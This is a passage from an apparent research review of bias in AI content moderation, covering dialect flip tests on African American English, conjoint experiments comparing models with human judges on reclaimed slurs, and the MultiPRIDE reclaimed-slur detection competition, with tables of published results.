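Adding the explicit marker "The African-American person said" also turns a statement into a report of one, and a model might be more lenient towards reported speech regardless of who was speaking. Adding "The person said" instead would measure that effect. Comparing two named speakers, rather than one named speaker and the bare sentence, would remove the effect because both versions would be reports.

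The marker also adds the name of a group to the text. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that the services relied heavily on terms such as "Blacks", "Jews" and "Gays", and tended to flag harmless descriptions that contained them. A language model might respond to "African-American" in the same way. Researchers could test for this with a control such as "An African-American person read the following", which keeps the term but makes the person a reader instead of the speaker.

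Rewriting a sentence in a dialect may also change its meaning, and Malik and colleagues had no human labels for the marked texts. If Llama-3-8B softened an insult while rewriting it, a flip from hateful to harmless would be correct. If it added a swearword, the opposite flip might be defensible. To check for such changes, speakers of the dialect could label a few hundred rewritten sentences without seeing the originals. If their labels differed from the original ones for 5% of sentences, and a model's verdicts flipped for 10%, up to half of those flips might be justified.

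This uncertainty also affects the finding that dialect causes more flips than naming the speaker. Naming the speaker adds four words to a sentence and leaves the rest unchanged, while rewriting it in dialect can change most of its words. GPT-4-turbo may have flipped four or five times as often on dialect simply because more of the text had changed. Separating the two explanations would require a control set of sentences reworded just as heavily in Standard English.

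### Controls for rewritten text

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) come closest to such a control in *Not Safe for All*, which studied filters that check the prompts people give to image generators. GPT-5.4 translated 2,216 toxic and 2,400 harmless prompts into five English dialects. The researchers also added random typos to the Standard English prompts until each was as far from the original as its dialect version, as measured by a model that represents texts as lists of numbers. After they subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect, a difference of up to 28 percentage points remained, so the filters were reacting to something about the dialects and not just to unusual spelling.

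The table shows how often three filters flagged prompts in Standard English and in AAE. Two of them, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, are openly available, and the third belongs to OpenAI.

| Filter and type of prompt | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---:|---:|
| NSFW-T, harmless prompts | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| NSFW-T, toxic prompts | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard, harmless prompts | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| LatentGuard, toxic prompts | 37.3% | 52.4% |
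| OpenAI Moderation, toxic prompts | 30.0% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T flagged about 16 points more of both the toxic and the harmless prompts when they were in AAE, so it became stricter towards the dialect without getting better at finding harm. OpenAI's filter became slightly more lenient and missed more toxic prompts. A single flip rate for all three filters would have hidden this difference. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as "over-flagging" toxic prompts in dialect, but the filter is meant to flag toxic prompts. It caught 15 points more of them in AAE, while its false alarms rose by about 4 points. A flip test would count those additional correct flags as errors.

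The pattern varied by dialect. NSFW-T flagged 43.8% of harmless prompts in Chicano English but about 8% in Jamaican English, roughly half its rate for Standard English. When the researchers retrained the same kind of filter on equal amounts of all six varieties, the extra false flags on dialect prompts disappeared, which suggests they came largely from the shortage of dialect in the training data.

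Typos are still an imperfect comparison, because they only misspell words, whereas a dialect version may replace them with ruder or more casual ones. In one of the study's toxic prompts, a boy who was "exhausted" became "tired as hell" in AAE. To check for such changes, Kim and colleagues had another model translate every dialect prompt back into Standard English, and found negligible differences in toxicity and meaning from the originals. But this check would miss the change if the model translated "tired as hell" back into "exhausted".

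*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) used a similar control when testing which traits models associate with people who write in dialect. It repeated the test with standard German in which each word had a 50% chance of being garbled. For every trait except "friendly", the models showed more bias against dialect than against garbled text. This makes it less likely that the bias is just a response to apparent misspellings, though the study didn't measure verdicts on harm.

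Another approach is to measure how much of a sentence's meaning a rewrite keeps. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used a model to score how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Sentences converted into five dialects by a rule-based program scored above 0.98 against their originals, higher than translations or sentences with scrambled letters. Real AAE tweets paired with human rewrites in Standard English scored 0.92, lower than Standard English with a few letters swapped (0.956).

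The lower score may reflect how people made the rewrites. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that the instructions for a widely used set of such pairs told crowdworkers to change vocabulary and formality as well as dialect. If a model rates the AAE tweet in a pair as more toxic, the cause may be its informality. Even a score of 0.98 wouldn't rule out a change in offensiveness, because adding one swearword to a long sentence can leave its overall meaning almost unchanged.

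Researchers can also discard doubtful pairs before counting flips. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) kept only examples that annotators found natural and on which the model's predictions were stable. It tested whether six open models continued AAE text in AAE or switched to standard English, and found that grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest bias. A flip test with this filter would cover fewer sentences, but its flips would be easier to interpret.

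### Toxicity ratings across 60 language varieties

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, measured accuracy instead of flips. They took ToxiGen statements that people had rated for harmful intent and converted them into 60 varieties of ten languages, using machine translation and rule-based rewriting. For one variety of Bengali, a speaker from Dhaka rephrased the sentences aloud and software transcribed the speech. Three small models, now superseded, rated each version from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely toxic).

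The table gives the accuracy of two of the models on some of the English varieties, after the researchers grouped the ratings into three levels.

| Variety of English | Aya-23 | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| Chicano | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| Irish | 59.0% | 60.7% |
| African American | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Australian | 60.8% | 58.7% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 59.1% | 58.3% |

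Both models lost 4.1 points on AAE. AAE was Aya-23's worst variety of the eleven, but Mistral NeMo did worse on five others, including Australian English, which carries far less stigma. So some of the loss probably comes from the rewriting itself. The figures don't show whether the models became harsher or more lenient. Also, the labels for every version came from people who had rated the original English.

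The researchers summarise such results in a dialectal consistency score, which is 1 minus the average difference in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects:

C = 1 − (1/m) × Σ |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on dialect i|

Here m is the number of dialects. For English, Aya-23 scored 97.7% and Mistral NeMo 96.1%. Little can be inferred from these scores about how often verdicts changed. A model that judges 60% of the standard texts and 60% of their dialect versions correctly gets a perfect score, even if it is right about largely different texts in each set. Its verdicts could have switched between right and wrong on up to 80% of the texts.

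Faisal and colleagues also conclude that the models were slightly less consistent across dialects than across languages. That comparison doesn't work, because the score for languages subtracts the variance of the accuracies, and variance squares the differences, which makes small fractions much smaller. Mistral NeMo's accuracy ranged from 63.5% in standard English to below 30% in both Sotho varieties tested, yet its consistency across languages was 98.75%.

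The models also had to report whether dialectal wording had affected their judgement. On average, the three models reported an effect for 23% of standard English statements and 62% of those in a dialect of the south-eastern United States. They evidently detected the dialect, but they saw only one version of each statement at a time, so they could not compare their verdicts on the two versions.

Averaged over all varieties, each of the three models agreed with the human ratings about 49% of the time. This was their weakest result by far, and low agreement remained the main problem in Faisal's published version (2025), which tested five models. The models disagreed with people about half the time even before dialect is considered, so the few points of extra error for AAE are a smaller problem.

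The penalty persists in more recent models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, and 18 of them gave AAE texts higher toxicity ratings, by 0.091 on average. That gap was about half the size of the one for intelligence, where 16 models gave AAE speakers lower ratings. Such consistency across models is unlikely to be chance, but it could have arisen because the AAE texts were slightly ruder than their counterparts.

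### Tweets by people who write African American English

Real tweets avoid the problems of machine-written dialect. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had language models label seven hate speech datasets, trained a classifier on each set of labels, and ran the classifiers on tweets in AAE and Standard English. The classifiers put AAE tweets in categories such as "hate" and "abuse" more often and had a higher false positive rate on them. A platform that trains a classifier on a language model's labels could therefore end up with the same bias that crowdworkers' labels caused in 2019.

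When Okpala and Cheng also mentioned the dialect in the prompt, the models assigned AAE tweets to the harmful categories more often. Sap and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, had become more lenient when told a tweet's likely dialect, perhaps because their instructions also explained AAE usage. A label on its own may just trigger a stereotype in the model, so developers who want to add one to make verdicts fairer should measure its effect first.

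Using natural tweets creates two problems that the 2019 studies also had. The AAE and Standard English tweets differ in content, and labellers who don't speak AAE may misjudge the AAE tweets.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) used better labels. African American annotators fluent in AAE labelled the tweets that made heavy use of it, and a false positive meant that a model detected anger where these annotators did not. GPT and BERT-based models had more than twice the false positive rate on AAE that they had on general American English. For SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, the rate rose from 25% to 60%. Because fluent speakers labelled the tweets, misreadings by annotators are unlikely to explain the gap. An angry tweet isn't necessarily toxic, but a model that mistakes ordinary AAE for anger could easily judge it hostile too.

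Posts in which Black speakers use the n-word among themselves combine dialect with a reclaimed slur. In a 2026 audit, Chance and Chang found that every system they tested did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Giving the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the reasons they gave more than their verdicts, and a flip test would have scored that stability as a strength.

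## Comparing models with people on posts that vary the author's race and sex, 2025

Flip tests compare a sentence with a speaker marker to one without. In a conjoint experiment, every post has an author, along with other attributes such as a topic, replies and likes. The researcher varies these attributes at random, has people or models choose between posts, and works out how much each attribute affected the choices. Because people and models can take the same test, researchers can check whether a model responds to an author's race the way people do.

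Thomas Davidson, the sociologist who led the work on the 2017 tweet dataset, used this design to study models that can read images. His preprint *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. His article in *Nature Human Behaviour* compared several models with people. A follow-up, *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026), gave the same posts to six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

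### Building 210,000 posts

Each post is an image that resembles a screenshot from X, formerly Twitter. Davidson had GPT-4 write the texts and then edited them by hand. The posts vary in six attributes.

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Slur | None, generic insult, sexist, anti-white, reclaimed anti-Black, homophobic, racist | 7 |
| Cursing | Yes, no | 2 |
| Topic | Sports, politics, entertainment, work, everyday life (ten texts each) | 50 |
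| Author | Black woman, Black man, white woman, white man, anonymous (ten versions each) | 50 |
| Reply | None, agreeing, disagreeing | 3 |
| Engagement | 0–5 likes, 25–50 likes | 2 |

Combining every value with every other gives the full set:

7 × 2 × 50 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 210,000

The slur, cursing and topic determine the wording, so there are 700 different texts. Each text appears in 300 versions that differ only in who posted it and how other users responded.

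Viewers have to infer the author's race and sex from a profile picture and a name, such as Tyra, Jayvon, Sarah or Seth, because the posts state neither. These implicit cues are closer than explicit labels to what a moderator would see. They also make a weak result harder to interpret, because a model might have failed to recognise the author's race, or recognised it and ignored it.

The design includes ingroup and outgroup speakers for every slur except the homophobic one. Black and white authors both use the anti-Black and anti-white slurs, and women and men both use the sexist one. No author is marked as gay or straight, so the experiment can't show whether people or models accept the homophobic slur from a gay man. It therefore doesn't test Dorn and colleagues' results about slurs for LGBTQ people.

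Every text also had to make sense with any of the slurs, which limits what the posts can be about. In one, the author complains about a film and asks who funds "these [SLUR] directors". In another, the author attacks the referees in a match. In posts like these, the author is insulting strangers rather than bantering with friends. Some posts are friendlier, such as one praising a basketball play, but a Black author using a reclaimed slur to insult a referee is a poor example of the speech that moderation systems most need to leave alone.

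### The policy and the choice

Davidson recruited 1,854 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. He set quotas for ethnicity, sex, sexual orientation and party, and included extra Black and LGBT+ participants. Each person saw 15 random pairs of posts, which gave 27,810 choices. The models later judged the same pairs.

People and models both received X's rule on hateful conduct. It prohibits direct attacks on people because of their race, sexual orientation, gender and other protected characteristics, and expresses particular concern about abuse that silences historically marginalised people. It doesn't mention reclaimed slurs or say that the author's identity matters. A person or model that treats Black and white authors differently under this rule is applying a norm that the rule doesn't state. Dorn and colleagues' definition of harm, by contrast,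 listed different criteria for ingroup and outgroup speakers.

The instructions for people and models may have differed. Davidson reports that people had to pick the post that was more likely to violate the policy. The models were asked which post "should be prioritized for manual review" according to the policy. A post with 26 likes isn't more likely to break a rule than one with 2, but a moderator might reasonably review it sooner. If a model gives more weight to likes than people do, this difference in wording could be part of the reason.

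The models and the people had to choose one post from each pair, even if neither or both violated the policy. In one pair, two authors used a generic insult, one about baseball players and the other about a basketball team's management. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that neither post violated the policy, but because it had to choose, it picked the one with more likes.

As a result, the experiment can't provide a removal rate or a false positive rate. A model that would delete every post containing a slur could make the same choices as one that would delete none, as long as both ranked the posts in the same order. Moderators do sometimes rank posts, for instance to decide what to review first.

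### Marginal effects and interactions

The usual measure in a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For a Black author compared with a white one, it is the change in the probability of choosing a post, averaged over all the other attributes:

AMCE = average of [P(chosen | Black author, other attributes) − P(chosen | white author, other attributes)]

Because of random assignment, posts by Black and white authors have the same mix of slurs, topics and likes, apart from chance differences. The AMCE can therefore be estimated as the difference between the two groups in the share of posts that people or models chose.

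This average, the AMCE, can hide a large effect of race on how people judge reclaimed slurs. In an invented example, people choose 60% of the posts with a reclaimed slur when the author is white and 45% when the author is Black, while the author's race makes no difference in the other six slur conditions. The effect for the reclaimed slur is −15 percentage points, but the AMCE weights all seven conditions equally, so it is only about −2 points (−15 / 7).

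The interaction between slur and author measures what the AMCE hides:

interaction = (Black − white, with the reclaimed slur) − (Black − white, with another slur)

In the example, the interaction is −15 − 0 = −15 points. Another model might choose Black authors' posts 15 points less often whatever they said, including when they used a slur against gay men. Its AMCE would be −15 and its interaction 0. That model would be lenient towards Black authors in general and would not account for reclamation.

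Davidson's experiment is large enough to measure such an interaction well. Its 27,810 pairs contain 55,620 posts, of which about 3,200 should show the reclaimed slur with a Black author and another 3,200 with a white one. With that many posts, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points. Only about 180 pairs should allow a direct comparison, with the reclaimed slur in both posts and a Black author for one and a white author for the other.

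### Reclaimed slurs and profile pictures

*Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that GPT-4o's choices resembled people's, particularly in recognising norms about marginalised groups' use of reclaimed slurs. This required GPT-4o to infer the author's race and apply a norm that the policy doesn't mention.

Additional prompting made GPT-4o more sensitive to context. A platform could use this to adjust a model that gives too little weight to the author's identity, but greater sensitivity isn't always an improvement. For example, if people choose a Black author's reclaimed slur 15 points less often than a white author's, a prompt that increases the model's difference from 15 points to 30 makes its judgements less like people's.

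The preprint also found that GPT-4o evaluated posts with more nuance when it had both visual and textual cues to identity than when it had only one. This is probably because a matching name and face leave less doubt about who the author is. Many names are common among both Black and white Americans, and a small picture can be ambiguous. The preprint used ten versions of each type of author, so it is unlikely that one unusual name or photograph explains the results.

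Pictures may introduce stereotypes as well as information. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) had models write stories for users whose sex was indicated either by a sentence such as "Hi! I'm a woman" or by an image. The gender bias score was 21.43 with text and 27.32 with images. However, the scores come from different models, the text-only Qwen2.5-7B and its image-reading counterpart, so training on images could explain the gap. The models were also writing stories rather than moderating posts, and the pictures showed the user rather than the author of a post. The result is a reason to test whether faces distort moderation decisions, but it doesn't show that they do.

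Agreement with people is a limited standard too, because it usually means matching their average. Suppose that a fifth of participants are Black and choose a Black author's reclaimed slur 30 percentage points less often than a white author's, while for everyone else the difference is 10 points. The average difference is then 14 points. A model that matched this average exactly would give the author's race less than half the weight that Black participants give it. Davidson recruited enough Black participants to make a separate comparison worthwhile, and for a slur against Black people their judgement is arguably more relevant.

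### Response times and reasoning length

In the follow-up, which measures effort, Davidson compared how long people took to choose with how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model used for reasoning before it answered. Three of the six models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, were among the strongest available in mid-2025 but have since been overtaken. The other three were smaller models with downloadable weights, and two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, came out in 2026.

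As Davidson expected, both people and models decided quickly when one post contained a much worse word than the other, and slowly when the slurs were the same. The table shows the increase in time or tokens for pairs in which both posts had the same slur or neither had one. Some percentages are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| | Increase when the slurs match |
|---|---:|
| People (time) | 31% |
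| Gemini 2.5 Pro (tokens) | 51% |
| o3 (tokens) | 107% |
| Gemma 4 26B (tokens) | 142% |
| Kimi-VL 16B (tokens) | 194% |
| Grok 4 (tokens) | 222% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (tokens) | 306% |

Across the 28 possible combinations of the seven slur conditions, the models' average reasoning length correlated with people's average response time at between 0.85 and 0.93. For individual pairs, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19, partly because a single person's response time is so noisy. Davidson suggests that platforms could use long reasoning as a sign that a case needs human review. On these figures, reasoning length would be much better at identifying difficult kinds of post than difficult individual posts.

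People and models mostly didn't take longer to judge pairs of posts that both had a reclaimed slur than pairs that both had a racist slur. They should have taken longer if they had to think harder about whether an author was entitled to use the reclaimed slur. Compared with the easiest pairing (no slur against a racist slur), people took 45% longer when both posts had the reclaimed slur and 43% longer when both had the racist one. Grok 4 used 4.7 times as many tokens as for the easiest pairing when both posts had the reclaimed slur, and 9 times as many when both had the racist one.

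This doesn't show that they ignored the author, because the averages combine different kinds of pairs. Anyone who knows the norm may find it easy to choose between a Black author and a white author using the same reclaimed slur, but hard to choose between two Black authors using it. Davidson already has the data to compare the times by author, which would show whether race made the choice easier.

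### What Gemini's summaries mention

Gemini 2.5 Pro provides summaries of its reasoning, and three people coded 200 of these summaries for the factors mentioned. Half came from pairs of posts with the same slur and half from pairs with different slurs. When the slurs differed, every summary mentioned the slur and 78% mentioned the topic. When the slurs matched, 95% mentioned the topic, and more summaries mentioned replies and likes.

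The author's race came up more often when both posts used the same slur, but the difference was right on the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). Davidson tested several factors, so a borderline result for one of them is weak evidence. The pattern is clearer in some individual summaries, where both posts used the reclaimed slur and Gemini discussed its different meaning in African American English and prioritised the white author's post.

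One such summary concerned posts by two women, Sarah and Tyra, who used the same racial slur. Gemini identified Sarah as white from her picture and called her post a clear violation by an outgroup member. It noted that Tyra was Black, considered that the word might be reclaimed, and chose Sarah's post. But because Sarah was attacking studio executives and Tyra was praising a basketball play, Gemini might have made the same choice if the authors had been swapped.

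Gemini didn't always treat race as relevant. For the two posts with a generic insult, its summary noted that the names Jamal and Scott could matter but sensibly concluded that they didn't, because neither text was about race.

These summaries may not describe how Gemini reached its choices. A model's explanation can include a factor that had no effect or omit one that did. The random assignment of authors provides a better test. If a model's choices shift when only the author changes, the author affected them, whether or not the explanation mentions the author.

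### Agreement on the hardest pairs

Overall, the six models chose the same post as the human judge from 68.5% (Kimi-VL) to 80.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the time. Most of this agreement came from ranking slurs by severity. When the two slurs were furthest apart in offensiveness, agreement was between 84% and 97%. When the slurs were at least three ranks apart, four of the models picked the post with the worse slur at least 98% of the time.

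When both posts contained the same slur, agreement between models and people fell to between 49% and 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The author's identity is most likely to decide the judgement in these pairs, because the slur doesn't distinguish the posts. So a model can agree with people on four fifths of all pairs without agreeing with them about when an author's race should count.

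Part of the low agreement comes from people disagreeing with each other. If 60% of the public would choose the first post in a pair, a model that always followed the majority would match a random participant only 60% of the time. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody can tell how close the models came to the highest possible agreement. Having ten people judge each of a few hundred same-slur pairs would show this.

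The order of the posts also affected two of the smaller models. Gemma 4 chose the first post 61% of the time and Kimi-VL 66%, compared with 49% for people. Kimi-VL would reach roughly 66% if it picked the first post automatically in about a third of pairs and judged the rest normally. The measured effect of every attribute would then be about a third smaller than its effect in the pairs the model judged normally. A weak effect of the author's race in such a model could therefore result partly from its preference for the first post.

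### People who gave the sender little weight

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the idea that people care who is speaking. In early 2019, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States eight invented posts each, and they reported the results in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025). The posts varied in what the sender said, whom the message attacked, the identities of the sender and the target, and how the target responded. Participants rated how hateful each post was and chose sanctions, so the results include the absolute judgements that Davidson's forced choice lacks.

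The content of a message had by far the largest effect. Calls for extreme violence scored 42 points higher on a 100-point scale of hatefulness than moderately discriminatory statements, and people were 55 percentage points more likely to want the platform to act on them. The targeted group mattered less. Posts against Muslim immigrants scored 7 points higher than posts against conservatives, and posts against women scored 4 points higher.

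The sender's identity had no detectable average effect. Munzert and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are with and without an effect. For every identity attribute, the data were at least seven times as likely without an effect as with one.

This result is compatible with people considering who the author is when they judge a reclaimed slur. The messages in this experiment were statements such as "Women should be killed", which no speaker's identity makes acceptable. The researchers also removed combinations in which the sender belonged to the group under attack, so the experiment never compared ingroup and outgroup speakers. It supports the view that a threat should get the same verdict whoever makes it, but it doesn't test whether people accept a word from one speaker and not another.

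Munzert and colleagues found that American participants were more tolerant of hate speech from people on their own political side. Averaging over all participants can hide this preference too. If left-wing participants are more lenient towards left-wing senders and right-wing participants are more lenient towards right-wing senders, the two preferences can cancel out, leaving an average effect of the sender's politics close to zero.

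People from the targeted communities did give considerable weight to the author's identity when they judged slurs. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the source of the posts in Chance and Chang's audit, examined when they would flag a post as hate speech. A statistical model used the author's group membership more often than any other feature to predict their decisions, though its importance varied between slurs. The analysis included each post twice, once with an ingroup author and once with an outgroup author, which makes membership stand out more than it would in an ordinary feed. Even so, the difference from Munzert's results is what one would expect if identity matters for slurs and not for threats.

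### Newer audits and a harder question

Two audits from November 2026 help show what Davidson's results leave open, although neither compares authors of different races. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) varied the target by giving language models matched sentences about different groups. Models had seemed to wrongly flag texts about some groups more than others, but most of that difference disappeared when the sentences matched. The researchers traced the difference to reclaimed slurs, which their test set includes only for certain groups. Better handling of reclaimed slurs might therefore remove much of the unequal treatment that such tests find.

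Chance and Chang's audit also tested GPT-4o, the model in Davidson's preprint, with much less favourable results. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with community annotators (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. GPT-4o's judgements of that word were therefore no better than chance, although it had seemed to follow human norms for the same word in Davidson's preprint.

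The input may explain part of this. Davidson's experiment gave GPT-4o names and faces, but Chance and Chang's gave it only text. When Chance and Chang's prompt didn't mention an ingroup author, the models' explanations of reclaimed uses of the n-word referred vaguely to "communities" and rarely to Black people. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 began to use the word "black" when the prompt told them to assume an ingroup author. Models seem more likely to mention the speaker's race when something in the input points to it.

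The bigger difference is that a model can get the interaction right in Davidson's experiment with a simple rule, that the reclaimed slur is worse from a white author than from a Black one. That rule would label every post reclaimed in Chance and Chang's experiment, because the annotators assumed that every author belonged to the group the slur targets. The models instead had to recognise when a Black author was using the word with contempt for other Black people. Showing a platform's model each author's name and picture would probably help it apply the rule, but it would still have to recognise contempt from the words and the conversation around them.

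## Testing whether an author's biography helps detect reclaimed slurs, 2026

The profile pictures in Davidson's experiment suggested an author's race and sex. Pictures rarely show whether someone is gay or transgender, but the short biography on a social media profile sometimes does. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition, tested whether these biographies help systems recognise reclaimed slurs. They usually didn't. Runs with biographies scored lower than runs without them in 15 of 24 comparisons and higher in the other 9.

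### Reclaimed or not reclaimed

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022, with 1,811 in Italian, 1,711 in English and 1,461 in Spanish. The organisers searched for terms connected with LGBTQ people, including neutral ones such as "trans" and "gay". They then kept posts that also contained words like "pride", "rainbow" or "rights", because reclaimed slurs are more common in such posts.

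Five native speakers judged each post. They came from a pool of 165 people that the organisers tried to balance by gender and LGBTQ identity. Each annotator answered yes or no to whether the post used its LGBTQ terms in a reclaimed way, and the majority answer became the reference label. Nineteen teams received 60% of the posts with labels for training, and the organisers tested their systems on the other 40%. Task A supplied only the text, while Task B added the author's biography for the Italian and Spanish posts, because the English source data had no biographies.

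The label "not reclaimed" covers harmless posts as well as abusive ones. One Italian post argues that trans people are human beings and not an ideology. It uses no slur, so it gets the same label as a post that abuses gay men. Le Pollotec, Apostol and Truică (2026), whose team was called NetGuardAI, describe this label as "Not Reclaimed/Hate", which doesn't clearly separate the harmless posts from the hateful ones. A platform that deleted every post with this label would delete defences of trans people along with the abuse.

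MultiPRIDE's precision and recall scores measure the detection of reclaimed posts rather than harmful ones, so they can't be compared with the harm verdicts in earlier experiments.

### Scores and agreement by language

The organisers ranked systems by macro F1 across the two labels.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts labelled reclaimed | 19.1% | 15.1% | 8.6% |
| Annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
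| Best macro F1, text only | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Best macro F1, with biographies | 0.902 | 0.738 | – |
| Macro F1 for labelling nothing reclaimed (calculated) | 0.447 | 0.459 | 0.477 |

The winning English system scored 0.642 overall but did much worse on reclaimed posts. It labelled 67 test posts as reclaimed, of which only 22 were, and it missed another 37 reclaimed posts. Its F1 was 0.35 for reclaimed posts and 0.93 for the rest, which are much easier to get right because they make up over 90% of the test.

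People also found the English posts hard. Krippendorff's alpha has the same reference points as Cohen's kappa, 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, so 0.16 is very low. A standard formula estimates how closely the average votes of two separate groups of five annotators would correlate:

r = 5α / (1 + 4α)

If alpha is taken as the typical correlation between two annotators, r is 0.88 for Italian, 0.68 for Spanish and 0.48 for English. Another five annotators would probably have labelled many of the English posts differently. Systems lose points on such posts even when their answers are reasonable, and more training can't fix that.

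Some individual labels are hard to defend. Visconti and Manzi (2026), in *SaFe Tweets at MultiPRIDE*, compare two English posts that both report other people's use of the same slur. One curses a comedian and the straight men who feel entitled to use the word, and is labelled "reclaimed". In the other, which is labelled "not reclaimed", someone at another table has just reminded the author that they are a [SLUR]. Traina, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *GRUPPETTOZZO at MultiPRIDE*, describe a post whose author enjoys saying the slur and whose LGBT friends all use it for each other. Their model classified this post as reclaimed and was marked wrong, although Bianchi counts banter among friends as one of the two main settings for reclamation.

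### Words that give away the answer

Italian systems had another advantage because a single word often revealed the label. The table shows how many reclaimed and other test posts contained certain terms.

| Term | Reclaimed | Not reclaimed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Italian: main slur for gay men, two letters swapped | 32 | 0 |
| Italian: the same slur, usual masculine spelling | 43 | 105 |
| Italian: "trans" | 5 | 451 |
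| Spanish: a common slur for gay men | 38 | 97 |
| Spanish: "queer" | 5 | 242 |
| English: main slur for gay men | 48 | 422 |
| English: "queer" | 17 | 104 |

A system could label every Italian post containing "trans" as not reclaimed and be right for 99% of those posts, which make up about 63% of the Italian test. The spelling with two letters swapped occurs only in reclaimed posts, so a second rule that labels posts with that spelling as reclaimed would find almost a quarter of the 139 reclaimed posts with no false positives. Neither rule requires understanding who is speaking or why. The swapped spelling may be a sign of an ingroup speaker, but the second rule would fail as soon as outsiders started using the spelling.

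Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, showed how well such cues can work. Their system added up weights for each word, pair of words and short sequence of letters. It came second in Italian with a macro F1 of 0.896, ahead of nearly all the neural networks. Even length was informative in the Italian training data, where reclaimed posts averaged 127 characters and the others 216.

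In English, the main slur for gay men is of almost no use for predicting whether a post is labelled as reclaimed, since about 10% of the posts containing it are, compared with 9% of all posts. Visconti and Manzi found that the six most frequent words in the English training data were the same for reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the search for pride-related words may also have created a shortcut. Traina and colleagues' model gave the label "reclaimed" to a Spanish post that thanked people for two works, one with a slur in its title, and ended in pride hashtags. The post celebrated LGBTQ culture but didn't reclaim the slur.

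A harder and more useful Italian test would include only the 148 posts that use the usual spelling of the main slur, 43 of which reclaim it. Ferrando and colleagues don't report systems' scores on those posts, so the high Italian scores can't show that any system learned to recognise reclamation.

### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted models

Most teams used encoders, fairly small models such as BERT that turn text into numbers for a classifier. Seventeen of the nineteen teams fine-tuned a language model, training it further on the labelled posts. Only four built their main system on a generative model, the type behind chatbots.

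A generative model won only in English. In *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE*, Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues (2026) name it as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that newer versions have replaced. However, the model identifier they print belongs to the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it isn't certain which one they ran. Their prompt defined reclamation, listed any known reclaimed terms in the post, and included the three most similar training posts with their labels. The system therefore used the competition's training data too, though they didn't fine-tune the model.

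The top system in English correctly identified 22 reclaimed posts, only one more than Visconti and Manzi's system, and both labelled 67 posts as reclaimed. Visconti and Manzi fine-tuned an encoder and had Llama 4 Scout, a much larger generative model, review the cases where the encoder's confidence was below 90%. Using Llama for every post worked less well. A team that used only fine-tuned encoders came third, with a score of 0.631.

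Alcántara and colleagues' system did worse in the other languages, coming ninth of 19 entries in Spanish and 22nd of 24 in Italian, counting the organisers' baselines. In Spanish, it found 80 of the 88 reclaimed posts but also wrongly labelled 116 others as reclaimed.

Prompts without examples from the training data could do much worse still. Crescenzi and colleagues gave two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, a short instruction in Italian and tested them on 218 posts. The smaller model labelled 216 of the posts as reclaimed and scored 0.17, and the larger one scored 0.43 with biographies. These results are weak evidence of how a leading model would do with a detailed prompt. MultiPRIDE is good evidence that an inexpensive encoder can do well when it has about a thousand labelled posts to learn from, but too few teams tried prompted models to show their limits.

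### Scores with and without biographies

The organisers had reason to expect biographies to help. In SardiStance, an earlier competition in the same Italian evaluation campaign, systems judged the stance of tweets much better when they had contextual information.

Macro F1 nevertheless fell in 15 of the 24 pairs of runs, which include the organisers' own baselines. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.03, with a median of −0.006. If biographies made no difference and each pair were equally likely to gain or lose, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time. The sizes of the changes are more informative, since all eight changes larger than 0.035 were losses.

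The next table gives error counts for some of the Italian scores, calculated from the published precision and recall. The Italian test has 725 posts, 139 of which contain reclaimed slurs. LlaNa, a fine-tuned encoder described in *LlaNa at MultiPRIDE* (Mercurio, Talluto and colleagues, 2026), had the best Italian score with biographies. Kenji-Endo is a small language model that Scozzaro, Rinaldi and colleagues trained from scratch on Italian text.

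| System | Reclaimed posts found: text only → with biographies | Others wrongly labelled reclaimed: text only → with biographies | Change in macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Organisers' baseline | 95 → 110 | 7 → 15 | +0.025 |
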